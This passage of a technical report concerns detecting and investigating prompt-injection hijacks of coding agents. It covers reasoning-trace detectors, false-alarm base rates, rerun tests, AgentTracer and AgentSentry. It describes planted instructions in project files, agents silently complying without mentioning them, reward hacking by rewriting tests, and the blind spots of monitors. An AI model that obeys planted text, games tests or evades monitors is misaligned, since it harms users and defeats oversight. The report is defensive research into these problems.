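Knowing which situations are risky is still useful, for example for deciding which sessions to review more closely. But a scanner that reads only the tool outputs might identify those situations without any reasoning trace.

A detector can also score well on a coding benchmark by recognising the problem instead of the cheating. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a coding agent passes its tests by cheating, for instance by rewriting a test instead of fixing the code. A small text classifier trained to find successful cheats had an AUC of 0.929 when runs on all problems were pooled, but only 0.737 when runs were compared within the same problem. Three problems accounted for 80% of the successful cheats, so recognising those three could be enough to achieve most of the pooled score.

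Sometimes the way a test set is built reveals which steps were attacked, as it did for the probes that Kale and Vishwanath examined. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested probes on a web agent by planting text in some steps of recorded runs. On two kinds of text injection, the probes scored 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier that used four numbers about each step scored 1.000. One of the numbers was how much longer the prompt was than its clean copy, which was zero for every clean step and positive for every attacked one. A classifier could therefore pass this test without reading the planted text, though a deployed detector would have no clean copy to compare with.

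Pairing each attacked run with a harmless but otherwise identical run solves this problem. In the calendar episode, the harmless run's contributors' guide would have an innocuous line of the same length in the same place as the injected one. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) does something similar with 1,000 harmless inputs that use the same templates as its attacks.

### One run is a noisy label

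Many benchmarks run each attack once and record whether it worked, but for agents that reason, a second run often ends differently. Jia and colleagues found that with reasoning on, two runs from the same state had the same outcome in 65% to 94% of cases, depending on the agent and the tasks.

Repeating the run and taking the majority outcome improves reliability slowly. If an agent complies three times in four, a single run gives the usual outcome 75% of the time, the majority of three runs gives it 84% of the time, and passing 90% takes seven runs. To reach 90% for Qwen3-8B, Jia and colleagues needed three runs per task in banking, seven on Slack, 11 in travel, and only one in office work, because the agent nearly always resisted there. For Nemotron, they needed 17 runs per task in banking.

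Whether this noise matters depends on when the detector runs. If it reads a complete run, the right label is what the agent did in that run, even if that was unusual. Errors come from applying one run's label to another, so a team that reruns an old benchmark to collect reasoning traces but keeps the old labels could mislabel between 6% and 35% of the traces.

Even correct labels limit the score of a detector that makes its prediction when the agent reads the injection, because the run can still end either way. In the invented test set, the detector ranked the states by their true risk but had an AUC of only 0.75, because a quarter of the runs ended in the less likely way. No prompt or larger model could have improved on that from the same input. The label for such a detector should be the fraction of reruns that end in a hijack, such as five out of eight.

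The label should also cover attempts that fail. When Jiang and colleagues let the agent edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful cheats had AUCs between 0.133 and 0.650 at finding all attempts, while those trained on attempts scored between 0.962 and 0.998. A score below 0.5 means the detector usually ranked cheating below honest work. It had effectively learned to do this because failed cheats were labelled as negatives. So if the calendar agent adds the planted address but misspells it, the run should still count as a hijack, even though the attacker gains nothing.

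### Cutting traces by fraction leaks their length

To test whether a detector can give early warning, researchers often cut each trace at a fixed fraction of its length. A 30% cut leaves 600 tokens of a 2,000-token trace but only 300 of a 1,000-token trace. The length of the cut text therefore reveals the full length of the trace to the detector, which nobody can know while the agent is still writing.

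Hijacked agents tended to reason longer in the tests by Jia and colleagues. On the banking tasks, length alone scored higher than GPT-4o did after reading 30% of the text. The scores therefore overstate how well every detector works, though comparisons between detectors that read the same truncated text are still fair.

A fairer test cuts every trace at the same token counts, such as 256, 512 and 1,024. Some runs will finish reasoning before the cut, so the detector will receive a complete plan. A team should report those runs separately, or its early-warning figure will include cases where the agent was about to act.

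Removing the reasoning is also an easy way to check for other leaks. Without it, a detector has nothing to distinguish two runs from the same state, so its within-state AUC must be exactly 0.5. Jia and colleagues confirmed this for their text detectors. A higher score would mean that something else in the input, such as a run number, reveals the label.

### How many alarms are real

Even an accurately measured AUC doesn't show what share of alarms will be false, because it doesn't depend on how common hijacks are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hijacked sessions and raises a false alarm in 4% of clean ones, close to the figures Meta gave for AlignmentCheck. If one session in 1,000 is hijacked, 100,000 sessions will include 100 hijacked ones and 99,900 clean ones. The detector will raise 80 true alarms and 3,996 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms will be real.

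| Hijacked sessions | True alarms in 100,000 sessions | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 40,000 | 2,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 8,000 | 3,600 | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 800 | 3,960 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 3,996 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

The top row has the same mix as Meta's benchmark. Real sessions are probably much nearer the bottom of the table. Hidden attacks were very rare in Nakibly and Babo's search of GitHub, though a team under targeted attack would face a higher rate.

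Catching more hijacks barely increases the share of alarms that are real. If one session in 1,000 is hijacked, a detector could catch every hijack and still only 2.4% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 4% to 0.08%. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a team would need to run the detector on roughly 3,750 clean sessions without a single false alarm.

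How much these false alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. If the harness refuses one call and the agent finds another way to finish, 3,996 false alarms may be tolerable. If a person spends five minutes on each, the total is 333 hours.

The false-alarm rate must also be measured per session, because a detector that runs before every change has many chances to raise a false alarm. At a rate of 4% per check, 20 independent checks would give at least one false alarm in 56% of clean sessions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured false alarms per output and per task for detectors that scan tool outputs. One detector flagged 30.1% of harmless outputs in AgentDojo, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

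That detector also flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, so its false-alarm rate on ordinary text did not predict its rate on an agent's tool outputs. A team therefore needs to measure false alarms on its own clean sessions, and again whenever it changes the agent. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) had to redo its false-alarm measurement because the original used attacked sessions in which the defence had stopped the attack. On ordinary sessions, the rate depended on the model. Some models habitually looked up stored notes and then sent an email, which was the sequence the detector looked for, while others sent nothing.

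A team can report the share of hijacks caught at a false-alarm rate it can tolerate, instead of a single AUC. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) does this with a limit of 10%. That limit is too high for routine use, because it would allow 9,990 false alarms in the example with one hijack in 1,000. The team should also choose the alarm threshold on separate clean sessions. When Pramod and colleagues did so for one model, their measure of well-timed alarms fell by about 0.12 on average in tests where harmful requests were split into innocent-looking parts.

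### A test set for coding agents

No published test set covers everything a reasoning detector for coding agents needs to get right. A suitable one would have at least these kinds of run:

| Kind of run | How to obtain it | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, with a legitimate agent-instruction file | Ordinary tasks in projects whose files a person has checked | No alarm |
| Agent notices the injection and refuses it | Attacked runs, including some that quote the planted line as a warning | No hijack alarm |
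| Agent neither mentions nor follows the injection | Attacked runs | No hijack alarm |
| Hijack with the injected instruction in the trace | Attacked runs that accept it as a normal step or credit it to the user | Alarm |
| Silent compliance | Attacked runs with full reasoning that never mentions the instruction | Alarm |
| Harm without adoption | Tasks in which running the tests also runs planted code | No hijack alarm, with any other security alarm counted separately |

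**Legitimate instruction files** are the most likely to cause false alarms. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) found that the detector PromptArmor mistook many harmless rule files for injections because such files consist of instructions. Zhu and colleagues collected 480 real instruction files from 85 repositories, including 234 named AGENTS.md and 110 named CLAUDE.md. These would be a good starting point for a test set, although they come mostly from popular projects. The set should also include genuine rules that look odd, such as a line the programmer herself added about a web address.

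A person has to check that these files are clean. In *SkillSecurer* (2026), a scanner flagged 45 of 130 agent skills (packaged instructions for agents) from a sample presumed harmless. Reviewers upheld 74 of its 87 findings as real weaknesses, though not as deliberate attacks. Without that review, all 87 findings would have counted as false positives.

The best way to check whether a detector is just reacting to alarming words is to test it on runs where the agent sees the planted text but refuses to follow it. Pramod and colleagues used AgentDojo to build a test with both runs where the agent carried out the injection and runs where it refused. A detector that judged the overall intent of the conversation had an AUC of 0.52. When the same model read the same messages but rated only the agent's current action, the AUC was 0.985.

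Asking detectors to rate actions did not eliminate false alarms. In the tests with split-up harmful requests, most of the models tried as detectors still flagged 28% to 48% of the runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. A coding agent that explains why it is ignoring a planted line could set off the same false alarm.

Silent hijacks, in which the agent follows the injection without mentioning it in its reasoning, are hard to collect because asking an agent for one changes what it is thinking about. Pramod and colleagues had a model write their hijacked runs on request and told it never to mention the injected task after completing it. Deleting the incriminating sentences from a real trace may also leave text unlike what an agent writes when it complies silently. Rerunning an open-weight coding agent many times from the exposure point and keeping the silent hijacks is slower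 but more realistic. If this yields only a dozen, the team should report that number with the result.

A reasoning detector should not be penalised for raising no hijack alarm on runs where an injection causes harm without the agent adopting the attacker's goal. The results should still include these runs as harm that reading the reasoning cannot prevent, because leaving them out would make the detector look like a more complete defence than it is.

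All runs from one repository should go in either the tuning set or the test set, so that the detector can't benefit from having seen the project. Runs that use the same wording of an attack should also stay in one set.

### Results for each kind of run

An overall score can hide a complete failure on one kind of run. Jiang and colleagues tested detectors on problems where the agent could edit the tests and on others where it could not. Qwen3-8B, prompted to act as a detector, had an AUC of 0.672 on the first group and 0.995 on the second. A classifier based on the structure of the final code and tests had an AUC of 0.988 on the first group and 0.500, no better than chance, on the second. Their overall AUCs were close, at 0.785 and 0.816, even though each detector did well on the group where the other did poorly.

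For a coding agent, the most informative figures are the false-alarm rates on legitimate instruction files and on refusals, and the shares of open and of silent hijacks caught, all measured at the same threshold. If a detector catches 95% of open hijacks and 10% of silent ones, its overall catch rate depends mainly on how many of each the team collected.

Timing should be measured separately, because an alarm at the wrong moment can still count as a catch. Pramod and colleagues give credit only if the first alarm comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the call that completes the harm. A detector that saw only the agent's latest message caught 81.5% of injection hijacks, but only 62.4% under this stricter rule. In the calendar episode, an alarm before the agent opens the guide would be right only by luck, and an alarm after the edit would be too late to prevent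 it.

### A comparison with actions alone

To find out whether the reasoning helps, a team should run the same model on the user's request and tool calls, with and without the reasoning, and compare the results at the same false-alarm rate. The version without reasoning is hard to beat because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged actual calls so well, which means the reasoning can add little once the agent has requested the call.

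The reasoning might still give a warning before the call. Comparing the detectors at fixed token counts would show whether it does. The reasoning might also help when the call looks like ordinary work, as in the AI Now Institute's security review. The test set needs enough hijacks of this kind to measure a difference. If the combined detector is no better in either case, the team is processing the reasoning, and protecting the secrets in it, for no benefit.

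Another check is to take two reruns from the same state, one hijacked and one not, and swap their reasoning while leaving the tool calls in place. If the detector's scores hardly change, it is relying on the calls, even if its explanation cites the agent's reasoning.

### Checking the labels by hand

A program can label part of the test set without a judge model. It can compare the configuration file before and after the run, or record whether planted code contacted a test server, as Zhu and colleagues did. A judge is necessary only for labels that require reading the trace, such as whether the agent mentions the injected instruction or refuses it.

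People should check a sample of those verdicts by labeling the runs themselves before seeing what the judge decided. The judge that Zhu and colleagues used for alerts agreed well with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the sample contained only 20 alerts, so the true share of alerts that the judge finds could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. For rare classes such as silent compliance, the sample should include far more of the relevant runs than a random draw would, and the team should correct for this when calculating overall rates.

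A second model is a weaker check than a person, because two models can make the same mistake. Jiang and colleagues used both: another model agreed with their judge on 95.9% of about 107,000 runs, and a human annotator agreed with the final labels on 97.0% of 305 runs. However, the human audit had only one annotator, who used a language model to help interpret the code, so it was not fully independent either.

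Labeling when a hijack begins is harder than labeling whether one occurred. When Pramod and colleagues had different models mark the first harmful commitment in 40 runs, the models chose the same message only 67.5% of the time. A team that scores early warnings should therefore measure how far each one comes before the tool call, because the log records the call's exact position.

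## Confirming a suspected hijack from actions and reruns

An investigation may begin with a detector's alarm, a strange sentence in a trace or an unexplained change. The investigator then has to find out whether planted text caused the agent's action, and can often do so from the tool calls and a set of reruns, even if the trace never mentions the planted text.

### From the suspect call to its source

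1. Find the suspect call. If a passage of reasoning raised the suspicion, start with the next call that changes something. If the trace shows nothing, compare the repository before and after the run and list every change the user did not ask for.
2. Search for the call's arguments in the user's request, the standing instructions and every earlier tool output.
3. Ask whether the user's request required this call, with these values.
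4. Find out who wrote the text that supplied the values.
5. Rerun the agent from the exposure point with and without that text, and compare how often it makes the call.
6. Return to the reasoning and check whether it fits the findings so far.

The search in step 2 should include outputs that the agent never cites. *Agent-Sentry* shows its reviewing model where each argument came from, and also marks outputs that the agent did not cite but could have read before the call. An exact search can still miss a value that the agent reformatted, and it cannot help with a call that has no arguments. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that ended with such a call, which cleared the agent's working memory.

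A match shows where a value probably came from, but the agent may have been right to use it. Yao and colleagues decide this by what the user delegated. If she asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, it may take the payee and the amount from that file. If she asks it to configure a system according to a manual, it may also follow the manual's steps. But if the manual refers to a spreadsheet, the agent may take only data from the spreadsheet.

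Planted facts are harder to judge because the user's task may require the tool call, and only a value in it may be wrong. The investigator then has to check that value against a source the attacker could not edit.

If the agent ran a program, the harm may not appear in its tool calls. Records of file access and network activity can show what the program did, and the tool-call log shows which call started it.

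### Comparing reruns

For step 5, the investigator restores the context as it was just after the planted text arrived and lets the agent continue several times in a sandbox. She then repeats the reruns with a harmless line in place of the planted one. She needs the unchanged reruns to show how often the agent makes the call with the planted text in place. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of how well models diagnose agent failures, uses a related method. It resets the environment to just before a chosen step, substitutes another action and measures how often the agent then completes its task. It compares the results with placebo reruns that keep the original action, as *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes.

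Suppose the calendar agent adds the address in five of eight reruns with the planted line and in none of eight without it. If the line made no difference, all five edits would land in the same group about 2.6% of the time. Three edits against none would be much weaker evidence, since all three would land in the same group by chance 20% of the time. The investigator should leave the original run out of both totals, because they chose it for containing the edit.

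The comparison also limits what she can say about the original run. If the agent makes the call at rate *p*₁ with the planted text and *p*₀ without it, the share of calls made with the text present that depended on it is at least

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

With rates of 60% and 20%, at least two thirds of the calls depended on the text, but up to a third might have happened anyway. If *p*₀ is zero, every call depended on the text. However, eight reruns in which the agent makes no edit can't establish that *p*₀ is zero, because the true rate could still be as high as 31%.

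The two versions of the context must differ only in the planted text. Kale and Vishwanath checked this for their pairs by replaying clean runs with the injection added. In 85% to 89% of pairs, the result matched the attacked prompt token for token. An investigator should make the same check on the text sent to the model. She can add a third set of reruns with what Kale and Vishwanath call a harmless look-alike, a message with the same format and apparent sender that asks for nothing. If the agent makes the suspect call only with the original message, the call depends on the instruction and not just on the odd format.

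If the agent makes the call equally often with and without the line, the instruction may have reached it through a second file, or the user's request may have prompted the call. If the agent makes the call in neither set of reruns, the investigator needs more reruns or a more faithful copy of the original state.

### AgentTracer: working backwards through the log

A busy agent's log may cover months of unrelated work. AgentTracer automates the search for the source, starting from a call that somebody has already found suspicious. It trims the log to start at the user request just before that call. A language model then extracts each decision from the agent's reasoning: what the agent relied on, what it intended to do and what it expected to affect. AgentTracer keeps only the decisions that match a successful tool call and links them into a graph.

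AgentTracer next compares each decision with what the user authorised, checking the action, its target and any conditions. General rules fill in steps the user didn't mention, such as finding a file before sending it. AgentTracer then traces the unauthorised steps back from the suspect call. If they lead to outside content, it reports an injection and the log line where the content entered. Otherwise it doesn't attribute the call to an injection, since the agent may have made a mistake.

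Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks, mixed with five months of ordinary Codex records containing 9,000 tool calls. It identified the exact line where the injection entered in 94.17% of cases. On average, it found 90.25% of the malicious calls, and 93.56% of the calls it reported were malicious. On a shared set of 100 attacks, it found the entry point in 94%, compared with 70% for Codex when asked to trace the attack directly and 76% for the best other tracing method.

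AgentTracer links calls using the decisions in the agent's reasoning. When the researchers linked them by time order instead, accuracy on another 100 attacks fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of malicious calls recovered fell from 90% to 59%. AgentTracer would therefore be less useful when the reasoning is hidden or when the agent follows the injection without mentioning it in its reasoning.

These figures are weak evidence of how often AgentTracer would attribute an innocent mistake to an injection, because every log in the main test contained a successful attack. In 100 clean logs, AgentTracer marked 38 of 394 steps as unauthorised. Manual review found 25 were real departures from the request, leaving 13 false alarms. But the researchers did not run the final tracing stage on these logs. An agent that misreads an ordinary file and then makes an unrequested edit could leave the same kind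 of path from outside content to a suspect call.

### AgentSentry: the rerun test on a live agent

AgentSentry, which is unrelated to Agent-Sentry despite the name, makes the comparison before the agent acts. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, describe it, the harness saves the agent's state after each tool output and reruns the next step without carrying out any calls. Some reruns replace the user's request with a fixed question about whether the tool output is trying to control the agent. The harness removes the passages that the model quotes in reply, then checks whether the agent still proposes the same call for the real request. The main score for a proposed call *a* is

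$$S = \hat{p}_{\text{original}}(a) - \hat{p}_{\text{cleaned}}(a)$$

where each term is the share of reruns that propose exactly that tool with exactly those arguments. In the calendar example, five edits in eight against none would give 0.625. A positive score leads to an alarm only if the fixed question also turns up an instruction whose effect disappears after cleaning. AgentSentry has two further triggers for attacks that develop over several steps. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text.

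In one AgentDojo run, the user wanted to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contained planted text about her email. The agent first proposed looking up a contact and creating the event, and it still proposed both when rerun with the planted text cleaned from its context. It did not repeat its third proposal, to read her unread email, so AgentSentry stopped that call. The planted text had been in the original context for all three proposals, but only the third depended on it.

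With AgentSentry, no attack succeeded in 949 attacked cases for each of three models, whereas 26% to 39% succeeded on average without a defence. The result for each model is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.39%. On clean tasks, AgentSentry intervened in 2% to 5% of cases and raised the average duration from 17 to 38 seconds.

The defence did less well on attacks that took effect after a delay, through stored memory or in scattered pieces, and 11 of 96 succeeded. In a separate set of 19 attacks adapted to the defence, two succeeded. Both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so the defence had no instruction to remove.

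The reported set-up uses a single rerun for each version of the context. That may be enough for a model that nearly always does the same thing, but not for an agent whose choice varies. If an agent made a call half the time regardless of the planted text, one pair of reruns would wrongly implicate the text 25% of the time. An investigator working after the event has no user waiting and can run more.

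### What hidden states can add

An investigator who doesn't know which of several hundred tool outputs contains planted text can use a probe to decide where to look first. Dong and colleagues' exposure probes usually need an open-weight agent, but the one for Qwen3-8B also worked on text from other models' runs, about as well as those models' own probes did. Dong and colleagues therefore suggest that a small open model could screen the records of a hosted agent. Kale and Vishwanath found false alarms in similar probes, which is a reason to read any output a probe selects before drawing a conclusion from it.

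Even a correct probe result shows only that the model was exposed to an injection, not that it adopted the injected instructions. Probes detected injections well in both Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B, with AUCs above 0.93. Yet in the same set of difficult tests, attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time against Qwen3-8B and 6.9% of the time against Gemma-4-31B.

| Method | What it needs | What a positive result supports |
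|---|---|---|
| Reruns by an investigator | A complete log, a restorable state and a suspected passage | The passage makes the call more likely |
| AgentTracer | A known suspicious call, the user's request, tool records and readable reasoning | The call leads back to a particular tool output |
| AgentSentry | Control of the harness and saved states, but no access to the model's internals | The proposed call depends on text in a tool output |
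| Exposure probe | Activations from an open-weight model and labelled training runs | The latest tool output probably contains planted text |

### How far a trace should move the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much weight a trace deserves. In odds form, with *H* for a hijack and *E* for what the trace shows, it is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

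The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often hijacked and clean runs produce such a trace. The rates below are invented for illustration, and a team would have to measure its own. The example starts from a 10% probability of a hijack, or odds of 1 to 9.

| What the full trace shows | Hijacked runs | Clean runs | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a hijack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
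| No mention of the instruction | 50% | 98% | 0.51 | 5% |
| A mention without adoption | 20% | 1.7% | 11.8 | 57% |
| Explicit adoption | 30% | 0.3% | 100 | 92% |

Silence only halves the probability, because half of the hijacked runs are silent too. Explicit adoption is strong evidence because clean runs rarely contain it, though an agent following a genuine project rule may also produce it.

The starting probability matters just as much. If only one run in 1,000 is a hijack, the same explicit adoption raises the probability to about 9%. An investigator who picks a run because of an unexplained edit can start with a much higher probability than a detector that reads every run. If the provider hid the reasoning, its absence should not change the probability.

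Evidence from an agent's tool calls can easily outweigh the lack of any sign of a hijack in its reasoning trace. Suppose that 5% of runs with no such sign are hijacked, and that an unrequested edit containing a value from an outside file appears in 95% of those hijacked runs and 0.5% of the clean ones. Finding such an edit would raise the probability of a hijack from 5% to over 90%.

These rates apply only to silent runs. Multiplying the ratio for an explicit adoption by the ratio for a matching edit would wrongly treat the two as independent. An agent that writes "I'll add the address" will usually add it, so the edit adds little evidence of a hijack.

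### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

The companies behind the most widely used coding agents keep the agent's private reasoning out of the checks that approve its actions, whereas AlignmentCheck and AgentTracer rely on that reasoning. The companies' decision affects many people because, according to Anthropic, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have run in auto mode by default since 14 August 2026.

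Anthropic withholds the agent's own text from that mode's classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it, and withholds tool outputs because they can carry hostile text. Even so, in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to clean up a pull request, for example, does not authorise overwriting its history.

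Delegation creates a similar problem. When one agent hands work to another, the second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task at the handoff, when it is still clear that an agent chose it.

Codex's reviewer receives tool outputs but not the agent's hidden reasoning. OpenAI does not explain in its documentation why it withholds the reasoning, but in a related post, Trębacz and colleagues argue that the reviewer should be separate because an agent trying to finish a task has a reason to treat approval as an obstacle.

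In their tests, the reviewer refused 99.3% of synthetic injection cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets or uploads. When they added destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure was 90.2%, although they considered many of the additional misses too minor to block. Red-teamers also managed to mislead the reviewer. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewer did not check the 9,280 that stayed inside the sandbox.

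Reading the reasoning can reveal a harmful purpose behind an action that looks harmless. AgentTracer's accuracy drops without the reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning can also connect calls that share no data. Neither company disputes this, since both treat monitoring the reasoning as a separate safeguard.

The disagreement is mostly about which check should be able to approve a call. An investigator can also avoid being swayed by the agent's arguments if she judges the calls against the request and writes down her verdict before reading the reasoning. If a sentence in the trace then changes her mind, the report should quote it.

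### Investigating the date-parsing episode

Suppose the programmer finds the unfamiliar address in her configuration file after the agent reports that the tests pass. The agent ran on an open-weight model, so she has its full reasoning, and nothing in it mentions the address.

She starts with the call that edited the file. The address is in its arguments, and she finds it in only one earlier place in the log, the contributors' guide that the agent opened at step 2. She had asked the agent to fix a failing test. The parser repair made the test pass, and neither the repair nor the changelog entry needed the address. The version history shows that an outside contributor added the line to the guide in a pull request, which a maintainer merged for its spelling corrections. No maintainer knows what the address is for.

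She restores the repository and the conversation to the moment after the agent opened the guide. With the original guide, the agent adds the address in five of eight reruns. With a harmless line of the same length in its place, the agent never adds it. She then rereads the original reasoning, which covers the date format, the repair and the changelog. Her report could say:

At step 2, the agent read a line in the contributors' guide telling AI agents to add a web address to the configuration file. After repairing the date parser, it made that edit, which the user had not requested and the repair did not need. The address appeared nowhere else in the material the agent had received. In reruns from step 2, the agent made the edit in five of eight attempts with the line present and in none of eight with a harmless replacement. The line very probably caused the edit, and we classify the run as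 a hijack. The agent never mentions the instruction in its full reasoning, so this is a case of silent compliance. We do not know why the instruction is missing from the reasoning. We found no sign that the application had used the address.

The report leaves out any claim that the agent hid its intentions, because a trace that doesn't mention them could equally come from a decision that was never written out. It also leaves out any claim that the contributor carried out an attack, because someone else may have been using the account identified in the version history, and the line's purpose is still unknown.

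Different findings would need different wording:

| Finding | What the report should say |
|---|---|
| The provider hid the reasoning | "The reasoning was not available to us", with no claim of silent compliance |
| The reasoning says the guide requires the address | "The agent cited the guide as its reason for the edit" |
| The investigator could not rerun the agent | "The edit matches the planted line, but we did not test whether the line caused it" |
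| The agent adds the address equally often without the line | "We did not establish what caused the edit" |
| The programmer had added the line herself | "The agent followed a project rule" |
| The agent read the line but left the file alone | "The agent was exposed to the instruction, and we found no action that served it" |
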